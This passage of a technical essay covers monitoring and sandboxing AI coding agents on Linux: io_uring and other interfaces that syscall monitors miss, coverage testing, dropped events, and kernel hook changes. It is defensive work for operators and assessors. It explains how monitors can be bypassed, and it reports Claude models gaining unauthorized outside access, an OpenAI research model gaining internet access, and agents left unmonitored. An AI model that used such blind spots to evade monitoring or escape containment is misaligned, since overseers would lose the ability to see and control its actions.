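Running the agent in a virtual machine also changes which interfaces an outside observer has to list. The agent can affect other systems only through what the virtual machine offers, such as its network card, its disks and any shared folders. That list is much shorter than a list of system calls, and a new operation in the guest kernel doesn't add to it. The list should also include vsock, a type of socket that connects a virtual machine to its host, because a gateway that observes only the ordinary network would miss it.

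A virtual machine limits what unobserved activity can affect, but it doesn't make that activity visible. A system-call monitor inside the guest misses operations submitted through io_uring, just as it does in a container. To learn which files the agent read, the operator still needs a monitor in the guest, where an agent with root access might be able to disable it.

In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers several nested layers to a single sandbox. The suggested design combines eBPF monitoring with gVisor, which handles a container's system calls in a separate program before they reach the host. akingscote notes that it then becomes difficult to process millions of signals from the layers quickly enough to act on them. An operator with one coding agent may not need that many layers, and would have to keep each one up to date.

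### Performance and useful features

Blocking new interfaces can deny programs improvements in both speed and security. In *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, a user of Docker 25 asked why the profile allowed Linux's older facility for asynchronous input and output but not its faster successor. Programs that can't use openat2 have to make their own checks on paths, which are easier to get wrong. Docker's profile also blocked Landlock when it was new.

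This is a good argument against refusing every new interface indefinitely, but a much weaker one against refusing an interface that a particular agent has no use for. Axboe's 35 percent gain came from a busy cache that spent much of its time on input and output. An agent that waits for a language model and then edits a few files would gain little. An operator can also easily reverse a refusal if a task turns out to need the interface, but can't recover records that the monitor never made.

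Exceptions can be narrow. In *seccomp_profile*, osmith copied Docker's profile into a project's own files so that the next change could restore only the io_uring calls. This is better than running a container with no profile, but the copy doesn't receive Docker's later changes. A copy made before 2026, for example, wouldn't block AF_ALG sockets. Whoever owns the exception should compare the copy with Docker's current profile at each review.

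### A decision for two agents

An operator whose agent compiles projects and runs their tests should refuse io_uring. In a 10-minute build that spends 30 seconds on file operations, io_uring would save about 8 seconds, or 1.3 percent, if it sped up those operations as much as it sped up Facebook's cache. Most build tools don't use io_uring anyway, and the Lix developers' experience suggests that refusing it will cause few problems. An occasional project whose tests require io_uring can run in a separate environment.

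The second agent tests changes to an application whose database is configured to use io_uring. The test suite takes 20 minutes. If io_uring also makes this suite 35 percent faster, the suite would take 27 minutes without it. At 50 runs a day, disabling io_uring would add almost six hours of machine time daily, so the operator would have good reason to keep it.

The agent itself still doesn't need io_uring, because the operator can run the database in its own container and let the agent query it over the network. The agent's container keeps Docker's default profile, and only the database's container gets an exception. This follows Google's principle of reserving io_uring for trusted components.

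On Linux 7.0 or later, the operator can also add filters. Suppose testing shows that the database uses only five operations, which read, write and flush files. The launcher permits those five and refuses the other 60. If the next kernel adds two operations, the filters will refuse them too, and the operator can decide later whether to let the database use them. LSM hooks record the permitted reads and writes.

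Separating the two containers creates a new concern, because some databases can read files or start programs on behalf of a privileged user. The agent's database account shouldn't have those powers. The operator should also keep the database's query log, because the hooks will attribute every file access to the database, not the agent.

| Inventory entry | Code-building agent | Agent that tests with a database |
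|---|---|---|
| io_uring | Refuse | Refuse for the agent; permit five operations for the database |
| Loading eBPF programs | Refuse | Refuse in both containers |
| Executable memory files | Refuse, after testing the builds | Refuse, after testing both containers |
| Code run by an interpreter | Keep; record when interpreters start and limit file access with Landlock | The same |
| Memory-mapped files | Keep; record mappings of sensitive files | Keep; put only invented data in the database |

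On kernels older than 7.0, the operator has to either permit all of io_uring in the database's container or block it entirely. Permitting all of it may be acceptable if the container runs only an approved database and can't reach the outside network. If the agent can install its own programs in that container, the operator should block io_uring and accept the slower tests.

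## Testing whether the monitor sees what it should

An operator's inventory of what to observe and what to block describes how the monitor should behave, but the monitor may behave differently. A hook can fail to attach, miss one variant of an operation, or record an operation without the file's name. The operator can't detect these failures from the ordinary log, because nobody knows how many operations the agent actually performed. In a coverage test, the tester performs a known number of harmless operations through each interface and checks how many appear in the monitor's record.

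### Running a coverage test

For each interface i, let nᵢ be the number of operations the tester performed and rᵢ the number the monitor recorded correctly. The coverage of that interface is:

cᵢ = rᵢ / nᵢ

The test has five steps:

1. List every interface in the inventory, including those the monitor isn't set up to observe.
2. For each one, write a small program that performs a fixed number of operations on files or servers made for the test. Give each operation its own label, such as a numbered file name.
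3. Count the completed operations without using the monitor or any of its hooks.
4. Wait for the monitor to store its records, then match them to the operations by label.
5. Report the coverage of each interface, along with the kernel version, the monitor version and any tests that didn't run.

The labels prevent missed and duplicate records from canceling out. If a monitor misses 10 of 100 file openings and records 10 others twice, its total is still 100.

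The tester's count of operations needs to be independent of the monitor's record. If both come from the same hook, an operation that bypasses the hook will be missing from both, and coverage will appear to be 100 percent. Counting the effects of the operations is safer.

| Interface | Harmless operation | Independent count | Expected record |
|---|---|---|---|
| openat2 | Open 100 numbered files | Successful results returned to the test program | 100 openings, with file names |
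| io_uring, writing | Write 100 numbered lines to a test file | Lines in the file afterward | 100 writes, attributed to the test program |
| io_uring, network | Make 100 connections to a test server | The server's own log | 100 connections, with the address |
| Program in a memory file | Start a program 100 times that adds one line to a file | Lines in the file afterward | 100 memory files created and 100 programs started |
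| Memory-mapped file | Map 100 numbered files | Successful results returned to the test program | 100 mappings, but no individual reads |
| Any interface the operator has blocked | Attempt one harmless use | The error returned to the test program | A refusal, if the monitor records refusals |

The io_uring tests need to run both with and without polling mode, since a monitor may handle only one. The tester should also decide beforehand what counts as a correct record. A reasonable minimum is the operation, the file or address, and the program responsible. An io_uring write attributed to a kernel thread would then count as a miss, even though the log contains an entry for it.

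To test a blocked interface, the tester should start the test program through the agent's normal launcher, because a separately opened shell may lack the launcher's filters.

Some monitors look for behavior that a tester can't easily produce on demand. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a monitor to catch models cheating during evaluations. To estimate how much the monitor missed, the institute compared its results with examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's totals as lower bounds. This comparison is weaker than a test with a known number of cases, because the cases people find by hand may also be the easiest for a monitor to find.

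### Public test suites

Test writers can borrow from public suites. The Linux Test Project's *Test catalog* describes a test of process accounting, a kernel facility that writes an entry to a file for each program that ends. The test turns accounting on, runs a dummy program and turns accounting off. It then has to search the file for that program's entry, because other programs may have added their own in the meantime. The Landlock tests in the Linux kernel's *selftests/landlock* instead use audit filters to keep out records from other programs.

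The suite closest to a coverage test is Linux Audit's *audit testsuite*, the regression tests for the kernel's audit system. It requires liburing, the usual library for io_uring, and 32-bit libraries for some tests. Those tests are worth keeping because 32-bit programs can reach the kernel through a different set of system call numbers. The suite has to run as root and changes the kernel's audit rules, so its documentation suggests backing them up first. Running it on a spare machine built from the production image would be safer than using a server that is running agents.

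Moore described the io_uring test contributed to the suite as "very basic". Moore had been using it while working on audit support for io_uring. A pass is evidence that the audit system records some io_uring activity, but not that it covers all 65 operations.

The audit suite also tests only whether the kernel produces the right records. An operator's monitor might use different hooks or discard those records before storing them. The operator can reuse the suite's operations but should replace the final check with a search of the monitor's own log.

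A report should name the test suite and its version. In Müller (2017), *audit-testsuite usage*, a developer who had reported using the audit suite had actually meant an older suite from HP that is common in formal security evaluations.

### Tests that cover only the watch list

The tests should come from the inventory, preferably written by someone who doesn't maintain the watch list. If there is simply one test for each hook, the tests cover only what the monitor already observes, and it can easily get a perfect score despite its blind spots.

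Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a search of past records. Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security evaluations. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The automated search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

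Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Even a perfect review of the original 141,000 transcripts could have missed the fourth incident. A request from outside the company exposed this gap, which is a good reason to let someone else choose part of the test material.

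A test can also exist without running. In July 2023, Garcia noted in a change to AppArmor, a Linux security module, that its io_uring tests "were not running as part of the test suite". The change made them run, but only on machines with the liburing development files. On other machines, the suite can pass without testing io_uring. The test report should therefore list skipped tests separately and count their interfaces as untested.

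### How a 99 percent average can hide a blind spot

Average coverage depends on how much activity goes through each interface. If wᵢ is the share of operations that use interface i, the average is:

C = Σ wᵢcᵢ

The following results are for an imagined monitor that has no hook for files opened through io_uring.

| Interface | Operations performed | Operations recorded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
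| openat | 6,000 | 6,000 | 100% |
| openat2 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 100% |
| Network connections by system call | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Program starts | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| File openings through io_uring | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **9,900** | **99%** |

The monitor misses every file opened through io_uring, but a summary that gives only the total would make it look as if the monitor misses one operation in 100 at random.

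The tester can unintentionally change the average by choosing how many operations to run on each interface. With 100 operations for each of the five interfaces, the same monitor would score 80 percent. Because the average depends on these choices, it is of little use for judging a monitor. The lowest figure in the table is more informative, as is the list of interfaces below an agreed minimum.

### Dropped events

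A monitor can miss operations even on an interface it covers. Many eBPF monitors place events in a buffer that a separate program reads. If events arrive faster than that program can process them, the buffer fills and the monitor loses some. Cui and colleagues mention event loss as a known problem in systems that trace activity through Linux audit records, and cite an earlier system that uses buffering to address it.

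A test of 100 operations on an idle machine will rarely fill a buffer, but a large build might, so the tester should repeat the test at the highest rate the agent is likely to produce, while the agent's usual programs are running.

In a test of 50,000 file writes, a monitor might record 48,500 and report 1,400 dropped events, leaving 100 writes unexplained. Coverage is 97 percent, because the dropped events are still missing from the record. A tester who excluded them would calculate 48,500 out of 48,600, or 99.8 percent, and hide most of the loss. The fix for the 1,400 drops is a larger buffer or better filtering inside the kernel. The other 100 need investigation, since they might have used a variant that the hook doesn't cover.

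### Testing the kernel that agents actually use

A container shares its host's kernel, so running the agent's container image on a developer's laptop tests the laptop's kernel, which may have different hooks, build options and security modules from the production kernel. The tester should use a machine with the same kernel package, startup settings, processor type and seccomp profile as production, and repeat the test when any of these changes. Chowdhury's io_uring tracer has automated tests that run across several kernels.

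Even the official audit suite can give confusing results in an unfamiliar environment. In *linux-next* (2021), a thread on the kernel mailing list, Christophe Leroy described running the suite on a 32-bit PowerPC version of Debian in an emulator. Many tests failed, and Leroy asked whether the kernel lacked some options. A developer replied that the system had no SELinux. The suite wasn't supposed to need it, but the developer didn't recall ever running the tests without it.

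A test can fail even when the monitor hasn't missed an operation. In *audit test results on lspp.10 kernel*, Knippers (2006) ran HP's audit tests on a new kernel. The tests for three system calls couldn't start because the kernel rejected a request to set up a watch, so the monitor's coverage of those calls remained unknown. Other tests ran but didn't find the right audit record, which may indicate a gap in the monitor. If a report combines both results as "failures", someone will look for the wrong fault.

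The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Kernel Selftests* recommends running the newest tests even on older stable kernels, because developers often add tests for bugs in existing code. An operator can likewise run the newest coverage tests on an older kernel, as long as that kernel is the one in production.

### How many runs are enough?

If a monitor records everything in a test, its true miss rate could still be above zero. Let p be the chance that the monitor misses something in a run. The chance of n independent runs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

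(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent runs with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For all but the smallest tests, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation. An operator with 10,000 agent sessions a month who relies on 30 clean runs can't rule out at this level of confidence that the monitor misses something in as many as 950 of those sessions.

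The runs have to be independent. When a program performs 1,000 writes in one run, every write tests the same hooks and the same monitor process. If the monitor sometimes fails to attach a hook at startup, it will probably record all of the writes or none of them, so the 1,000 writes count as one test for that fault. Repeating the test requires restarting the monitor before each run.

Agent-Warden's 30 clean runs in each configuration put an upper bound of 9.5 percent on that configuration's miss rate. Combining all 120 runs lowers the bound to 2.5 percent, but only if the two versions of the tool and the two processor types have the same miss rate. One faulty configuration could go unnoticed, since a 9 percent miss rate would still produce 30 clean runs about 6 percent of the time. All 120 runs used Linux 6.8 and the same scripted workload, so the bounds may not hold for other kernels or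 tasks. Neither bound applies to io_uring or mapped files, which the prototype doesn't observe.

If an interface has had no test runs, a tester can't rule out that the monitor misses everything done through it. Extra runs on openat don't make up for not testing io_uring. A tester with time for 300 runs across 10 interfaces should generally do 30 on each rather than all 300 on one. The first run on an interface usually reveals a missing hook, and the rest help find intermittent faults.

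If one of the 30 runs contains a miss, the upper bound rises to about 14.9 percent. The tester should find the cause before running the test again. Repeating the test until it produces no misses and reporting only that result would make the calculation meaningless.

### What an outside assessor should ask for

A customer, auditor or evaluation group may have to judge a monitor it didn't build. The operator's statement that the monitor passed its tests isn't enough, for all the reasons above. An assessor can ask for the following:

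| Request | What to check |
|---|---|
| The interface inventory and the watch list | Which interfaces are on the first list but not the second, and who accepted each gap |
| Coverage results for each interface | The number of operations performed and recorded, the number of independent runs, and every skipped or failed test |
| The test programs and their versions | Whether the count is independent of the monitor |
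| Kernel versions and settings for test and production machines | Whether they match |
| Dropped-event counts from ordinary use | Whether losses rise during busy periods |
| A list of running agents from a source outside the monitoring team, such as billing records | Whether any agents are missing from the monitor's own list |
| Reports of past monitoring failures | How long each one lasted and how someone found it |
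| Access to a machine configured like production | Whether the assessor can choose an interface and repeat its test |

If time is short, the last request is probably the most valuable. An assessor can learn more by picking three interfaces without warning and testing them than by reading a long summary of tests the operator selected.

How often a monitor is tested also matters. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document of the same name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological risks. A single successful test before such a gap would not detect it. Monthly tests that covered the classifier could have limited the gap to about a month.

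Monitors also have to cover every place where agents run. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims that evaluators working inside an AI company could test. The first is that monitors cover all of the company's internal deployments, and the second is that they would detect a rogue deployment. It makes sense to test these separately, because a monitor with a complete record can still fail to recognize harmful activity. The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

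The first claim can fail because some agents aren't monitored at all. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists disclosures from Anthropic's risk report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Comparing a list of all running agents with the monitor's own list might have revealed them, but checking the monitor's hooks wouldn't have.

Companies often don't publish the total needed to calculate monitoring coverage. In August 2026, OpenAI said its expanded monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. The 20 percent figure is compatible with monitoring half of the total, which would add 10 percent to OpenAI's computing, or a tenth, which would add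 only 2 percent.

### METR's review of Anthropic

An assessor might receive a document like Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which has an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use of its models. The appendix has separate parts on reviewing activity afterward, evaluating those reviews, blocking actions, and important limitations. This kind of monitoring examines what AI agents do across a company, which is a much broader scope than that of kernel hooks, but an assessor has to check its coverage in the same way.

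METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. It covers misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

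The reviewers' most relevant finding for monitoring came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An assessor who works only from published documents could therefore reach a more favorable conclusion than the full evidence supports.

The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they judged the company's account of its monitoring and did not measure coverage themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments, and these changes did not affect their conclusions.

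METR had more access for a second review, published on 5 November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four AI companies, includes a similar statement about redactions. An assessor should agree on such terms before starting, because otherwise readers can't tell whether an omitted detail was a trade secret or a failed test.

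### OpenAI's containment tests and its 35-second halt

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. Continual testing should find a new gap sooner than an annual review would. But a month without a successful escape is little evidence about routes that no model tried, so an assessor should ask for a list of the routes tried and the number of attempts on each.

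OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping its models. According to the company's *Control Room*, the system covers every research workload in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An assessor could test the coverage claim by comparing the system's list of workloads with the records of the computers that run them.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated process decides to stop the job. OpenAI's stated aim in August was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and the decision was immediate, the model could continue for 30 minutes and 35 seconds. If the monitor didn't cover the interface being used, it might not raise an alert, and a fast halt wouldn't help.

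OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. This is safer than a monitor that fails silently, because people will notice when their jobs stop. An assessor can ask for a drill in which staff disable Control Room, and for the times from all previous halts. If OpenAI ran 30 independent drills and every halt finished within 35 seconds, the upper bound on the share of slower halts would still be 9.5 percent.

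## Keeping coverage current as the kernel changes

A coverage test measures one version of a monitor on one kernel, and a kernel upgrade can make the test's result wrong. The new kernel may add an interface that the monitor doesn't observe, as Linux 5.6 did with openat2. It may also change a hook that the monitor uses, so that the monitor can't attach to it or gets less information from it.

Kernel developers may have to do some work before a monitor's developers can start covering a new interface, and with io_uring this took years. Adapting a monitor to a changed hook is usually a small job, but somebody has to notice the change first.

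### Two and a half years without audit records

When io_uring reached users in May 2019, the kernel's ordinary permission checks already applied to its operations, but the audit system had no record type for them. The kernel also lacked LSM hooks for features that ordinary system calls don't have, such as submitting a request with credentials registered earlier.

On 21 May 2021, Paul Moore, a maintainer of SELinux and the audit system, posted nine patches to address both problems, titled *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring* (Moore, 2021). He called them "still rather crude" and asked for easy ways to test registered credentials, polling mode and rings shared between processes. Another developer had posted two overlapping patches earlier that week.

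Much of the work was needed because the audit system was designed as if every operation were a system call. An io_uring request may run on a worker thread or the polling thread, where the application has no call in progress. Moore (2021) solved this in *audit, io_uring, io-wq* by giving those threads their own audit storage and recording each operation when the kernel issues it.

Axboe (2021), in *audit,io_uring,io-wq*, proposed controlling this with a flag that exempts individual operations, so that the kernel would audit a new operation by default even if its author had never thought about auditing. In the same discussion, Moore said that several Linux distributions add a rule that effectively switches auditing off. An operator who relies on audit records therefore has to check the machine's rules as well as its kernel version.

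Moore posted one revision in August and two in September. The io_uring developers received all three but didn't comment. On 1 November, Moore asked Torvalds to merge the work (Moore, *SELinux patches for v5.16*, 2021). Torvalds declined at first because nothing in the commit messages showed that the io_uring developers had taken part. After Moore replied with links to the discussions, Torvalds apologized for missing a note about them and merged the patches. The exchange took less than five hours. Linux 5.16 came out on 9 January 2022, according to LWN's *Kernel release status* (2022).

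### Choosing which operations to audit

The merged version audits only some io_uring operations. Moore explained this in October 2021, after Steve Grubb, who works on the audit tools, asked whether the kernel would really audit reads made through io_uring. Briggs had thought that administrators could change which operations were audited, then realized that the kernel offered no way to do so.

Not auditing reads keeps the volume of records manageable, and the record of a file being opened already identifies the file. But choosing which operations to audit creates another list that somebody has to maintain, and in his patch Moore warned developers to take "great care" that security-relevant operations don't bypass auditing.

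Kernel developers later exempted some operations that should have been audited and audited some that could have been exempt. For example, one new operation sends network messages without first copying the data. Its entry in the table carried the exemption flag, although the kernel audits the ordinary version, so a program could send messages this way without leaving an audit record. Moore reported the error, and Axboe removed the flag in *io_uring/opdef*.

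The opposite error involved an operation that receives network data. It had no exemption flag, so the kernel logged it, unlike other reads. Robaina (2026) added the flag in *io_uring, audit*, and Axboe accepted the patch on 16 June 2026. Axboe's default helped here because forgetting about auditing led to unwanted records, which people can find by reading the log, rather than missing ones. The default couldn't prevent the first error, because someone had set the flag by mistake.

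One reason Robaina gave for the patch was to match a table in the audit tools. Moore approved the patch but pointed out that the tools' table depends on the kernel's, not the other way round. If a monitor has its own table of io_uring operations, that table also depends on the kernel's, so the monitor's developers should update it from the kernel source at each release. The monitor should also log an unfamiliar operation by number instead of discarding it.

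Some exemptions are matters of judgment. Briggs proposed skipping two operations that read extended attributes, which are extra data attached to a file, because they were "not particularly interesting security-wise". That is reasonable for most machines, but an operator who keeps sensitive labels in those attributes would want those reads recorded. The inventory should therefore list exempted operations separately from audited ones.

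### Command passthrough

Linux 5.19 added command passthrough, an io_uring operation that carries device-specific commands. The io_uring developers merged it without an LSM hook, so security modules had no check of their own for these commands.

Luis Chamberlain, a kernel developer, proposed a hook in mid-July 2022, only weeks before the release (Chamberlain 2022, *lsm,io_uring*). Moore objected that the meaning of a command depends on the device, so a security module would probably have to allow all commands for a device or none. Casey Schaufler, who maintains the security module Smack, complained that every module would need to understand details of every part of the kernel that accepted such commands. Chamberlain acknowledged the weakness but argued that being able to refuse the operation was better than having no control.

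The discussion then turned to who should have noticed the missing hook. Moore's main points were:

- Security developers had raised concerns about the feature earlier that year, and the io_uring developers had largely ignored them.
- Nobody notified the security developers when the code was merged.
- Axboe had written the basic framework, and so knew about the feature.
- After the similar omission of audit support from the original io_uring, it was harder to treat this as an honest oversight.

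Axboe accepted that the hook should have been part of the original patches but rejected any suggestion of ill intent. Axboe wrote the framework, and another developer, Kanchan, took over and completed it. The developers had discussed the feature at a summit that year, and Axboe didn't recall anyone mentioning the missing hook. Axboe didn't use Linux's security modules or know anyone who did, and thought that people "just don't think of adding these hooks". Hooks also add processing time and maintenance work, so developers are less motivated to add them.

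Chamberlain replied that the issue had come up at the time. Chamberlain had described it to Kanchan as a priority, but it was put off until "eventually". Schaufler (2022), in *lsm,io_uring*, also saw no ill intent but disputed the idea that few people use security modules, estimating that well over 6 billion deployed systems use them, including every Android device.

Readers of LWN's article *Security requirements for new kernel features* continued the argument. khuey (2022) asked how this differed from the older ioctl call. Schaufler replied that security modules had never handled ioctl satisfactorily and that developers had already had the chance to learn from it. jezuch (2022) quoted the article's list of other things kernel developers must remember, including locking, memory management, processors being added or removed, and power management. With that many requirements, even careful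 developers are likely to miss some.

Axboe's explanation shows how one developer can miss a hook, but it doesn't explain the whole episode, because some people knew about this gap before the release. Kernel developers had no rule requiring the hook before the feature could be merged. A monitor's maintainer is in a weaker position than Moore was because they have no say over what enters the kernel. They should assume that a new operation may arrive without a suitable hook.

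The two sides quickly agreed on the repair. Axboe thought that rushing a hook into Linux 5.19 just before its release would produce a worse result, so they planned it for the next version, with a backport to the 5.19 series. Moore (2022) posted the patches, *LSM hooks for IORING_OP_URING_CMD*, on 22 August with a matching SELinux check. The patches also made /dev/null, which discards whatever it receives, accept passthrough commands so that developers could test the hook without special hardware. Coverage tests can use /dev/null in the same way.

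Chamberlain's commit of 26 August added 18 lines across five files. In the commit message, Chamberlain wrote only that the hook lets security modules "at least reject" the operation. A monitor attached to the hook can record that a program sent a command to a device, but interpreting the command would still require knowledge of that device.

### The coverage lag at each step

Coverage lag is the time from an interface's release until a given monitor can observe it. In the table below, the monitor is the kernel's own audit and LSM facilities, and lag is measured in calendar months.

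| Interface | Released | Step toward coverage | Date of step | Months since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| io_uring | May 2019 | First audit and LSM patches | May 2021 | 24 |
| io_uring | May 2019 | Torvalds merges the patches | November 2021 | 30 |
| io_uring | May 2019 | Release in Linux 5.16 | January 2022 | 32 |
| Opening files through io_uring | March 2020 | Release of audit support in Linux 5.16 | January 2022 | 22 |
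| Command passthrough | July 2022 | Commit of the LSM hook | August 2022 | 1 |

Most of io_uring's lag passed before anyone posted a patch. Discussion and revision then took about six months, and the wait for a release took two more. Faster review would therefore have saved much less time than earlier notice. Command passthrough had a far shorter lag because Chamberlain was working on the hook before the release.

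The figures are minimums for an operator because August 2022 is only the date of the commit, which distributions still had to ship. A separate monitor also needs its own update, and Falco's plugin for io_uring appeared only in 2025.

The lag may also differ from the time during which a particular operator was exposed. If t₁ is the date when the operator installs a kernel with the new interface and t₂ is the date when the operator's monitor covers it, the exposure is:

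E = max(0, t₂ − t₁)

Suppose an operator relied on audit records, installed Linux 5.6 in July 2020 and moved to 5.16 in March 2022. For those 20 months, a program on its machines could open files through io_uring without an audit record of the operation. A second operator, who went straight from Linux 5.4 to 5.16, had no such period because 5.4 couldn't open files through io_uring, though programs on both operators' machines could read and write through it. An operator usually can't influence when monitoring support for a new interface becomes available, but can choose when to install a kernel that includes the interface, or block the interface until that support is available.

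### How uringscope follows a request

A monitor can also lose coverage of an interface it already observes. Chowdhury's uringscope, published in June 2026, addresses this problem for io_uring. It attaches eBPF programs to the kernel's io_uring tracepoints and reconstructs each request from the resulting events. Chowdhury built it to diagnose slow storage, but a security monitor that uses tracepoints has to solve the same problems.

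After a program submits a request, the kernel can handle it in three ways:

1. It completes the request immediately.
2. If the data isn't ready but the kernel can wait for a notification, it sets the request aside and tries again later.
3. If the request has to block, as when a program flushes a file to disk, the kernel passes it to a worker thread.

The kernel then posts a result to the completion queue, or takes a slower route if the queue is full. Each of these transitions has one tracepoint. If one changes, a monitor may still record that a request started but not how it ended.

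uringscope connects the events using the memory address of the kernel's record of the request, which stays the same from submission to completion. Tracepoints before Linux 5.19 don't support this method, so there the tool matches events by the ring and the label that the program chose. Programs often reuse labels, which makes this match less reliable.

Linked requests run in order, so the second may wait a long time before it starts. A single request can also produce many results, for example when a server keeps accepting connections. A monitor that discards its entry for a request after the first result would treat later results as unrelated events. uringscope keeps the entry while the kernel indicates that more results will follow, and it counts any results that it can't match to a request.

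No kernel tracepoint covers the time before a program submits a request or the moment it collects the result. This matters little for most security records, because the operation happens between those points.

The entry for each outstanding request takes 48 bytes and holds times, the operation, the program's label, the owning process and the memory buffer involved, but no file name. To build a security monitor from this design, a developer would have to add the file name, perhaps from an LSM hook.

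### Six tracepoint changes between Linux 5.15 and 6.17

Linux developers don't promise to keep tracepoints stable. Chowdhury lists six changes that uringscope has to handle.

| Change | Linux version | uringscope's response |
|---|---|---|
| New name for the submission tracepoint | 5.18 to 6.0 | Two versions of the program |
| New location for the request's label | 5.19 | One program that handles both layouts |
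| Added tracepoint for a full completion queue | 5.19 | Use it if present |
| Added tracepoint for incomplete writes | 6.0 | Use it if present |
| Added tracepoint for results delivered in batches | 6.1 | Use it if present |
| Single structure in place of separate arguments at completion | 6.17 | Another version of the program |

eBPF developers usually deal with moved data through CO-RE, short for "Compile Once, Run Everywhere". The kernel carries a description of its own data structures, and CO-RE uses it to correct the positions in a program when the program loads. This handles the second change in the table but not a new name or a different set of arguments.

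For those cases, uringscope contains alternative programs. Its 18 kernel programs include four for the completion tracepoint and two for submission. At startup, the tool checks the running kernel's description, enables the suitable versions and disables the rest. If a tracepoint is missing, the tool loses one feature but keeps running.

The last change tested this design, because Linux 6.17 came out after Chowdhury had written the tool. uringscope needed about 40 new lines to support the new form of the completion tracepoint. The tool can choose automatically among the forms it already supports, but a person still has to add support for a new one. An earlier tracing tool, uring-trace, supports only Linux 6.1 to 6.7.

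One of the four completion programs is a fallback that only counts events. That is sensible for a performance tool, but a security monitor using such a fallback would record that 5,000 requests had finished without recording what they were. Keeping the monitor running is still better than stopping it, provided that the loss of detail raises an alarm. At startup, uringscope prints a summary of the version selected for each feature, and a monitor could send the same information to whoever is on duty.

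Chowdhury also runs automated tests every night on Linux 5.15, 6.1, 6.6, 6.8, 6.12 and the current development kernel. Each test starts the kernel, runs a known workload, checks that the expected features work and saves the tracepoint formats. Because the tests include the development kernel, a developer can find a change before users receive it. Comparing the formats saved on two nights makes the cause of a failure easier to find.

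The paper's performance and fault-detection results come from Linux 6.17. On 6.6, Chowdhury confirmed from the loading logs that the tool chose the right programs. On 5.15, the tool reports only counts and doesn't show which requests went to worker threads. The claim that one program covers 5.15 to 6.17 is therefore true in that it runs on all of them, but the amount of detail varies by version.

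The kernel's behavior can change even when its tracepoints don't. Users of earlier kernels often reported that reads went to worker threads, but Linux 6.17 sent almost none there in 14.27 million reads that started with an empty file cache. Writes and flushes still went to worker threads every time. A test that checks for reads on a worker thread could fail on a newer kernel for this reason alone.

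### What complete io_uring records cost

Every request produces at least a submission event and a completion event, so at a million requests a second, a monitor has to process at least two million events a second. Sending all of these out of the kernel is a substantial workload, so uringscope's default mode computes totals inside the kernel. A second mode sends a record for every request.

Chowdhury compared the default mode with perf, a standard Linux tracing tool, and reported the median of five runs. The storage drive was the bottleneck in the first three workloads. The fourth used a simulated drive that responds almost instantly, so all the monitoring work slowed the program.

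| Workload | Throughput lost with uringscope | Throughput lost with perf |
|---|---|---|
| Reads directly from the drive | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Writes followed by flushes | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Reads starting with an empty file cache | 9.9% | 13.3% |
| Simulated drive at full speed | 31.9% | 40.2% |

On real storage, the loss therefore ranged from 0.7 to 9.9 percent. The measurements come from one virtual machine, and the difference between 2.2 and 2.3 percent is too small to be meaningful.

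The second mode is more relevant to security work because totals can't show which process made a particular request. On the simulated drive, it added 1,221 nanoseconds to each request, reduced throughput by 49.5 percent, and kept another processor core busy collecting records. In one run, it captured all 28.6 million requests, at about 420,000 a second.

An agent will seldom work at that speed. At 1,000 requests a second, an overhead of 1,221 nanoseconds per request adds up to about 1.2 milliseconds of processing per second, or 0.12 percent of one core. Strace, which added 44.4 microseconds per request, would use 4.4 percent. A monitor that covers only the agent's own rings can therefore probably record every request with little overhead. If the agent shares a machine with a busy database, the filter has to run inside the kernel to keep the database's events out.

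### How often other hooks change

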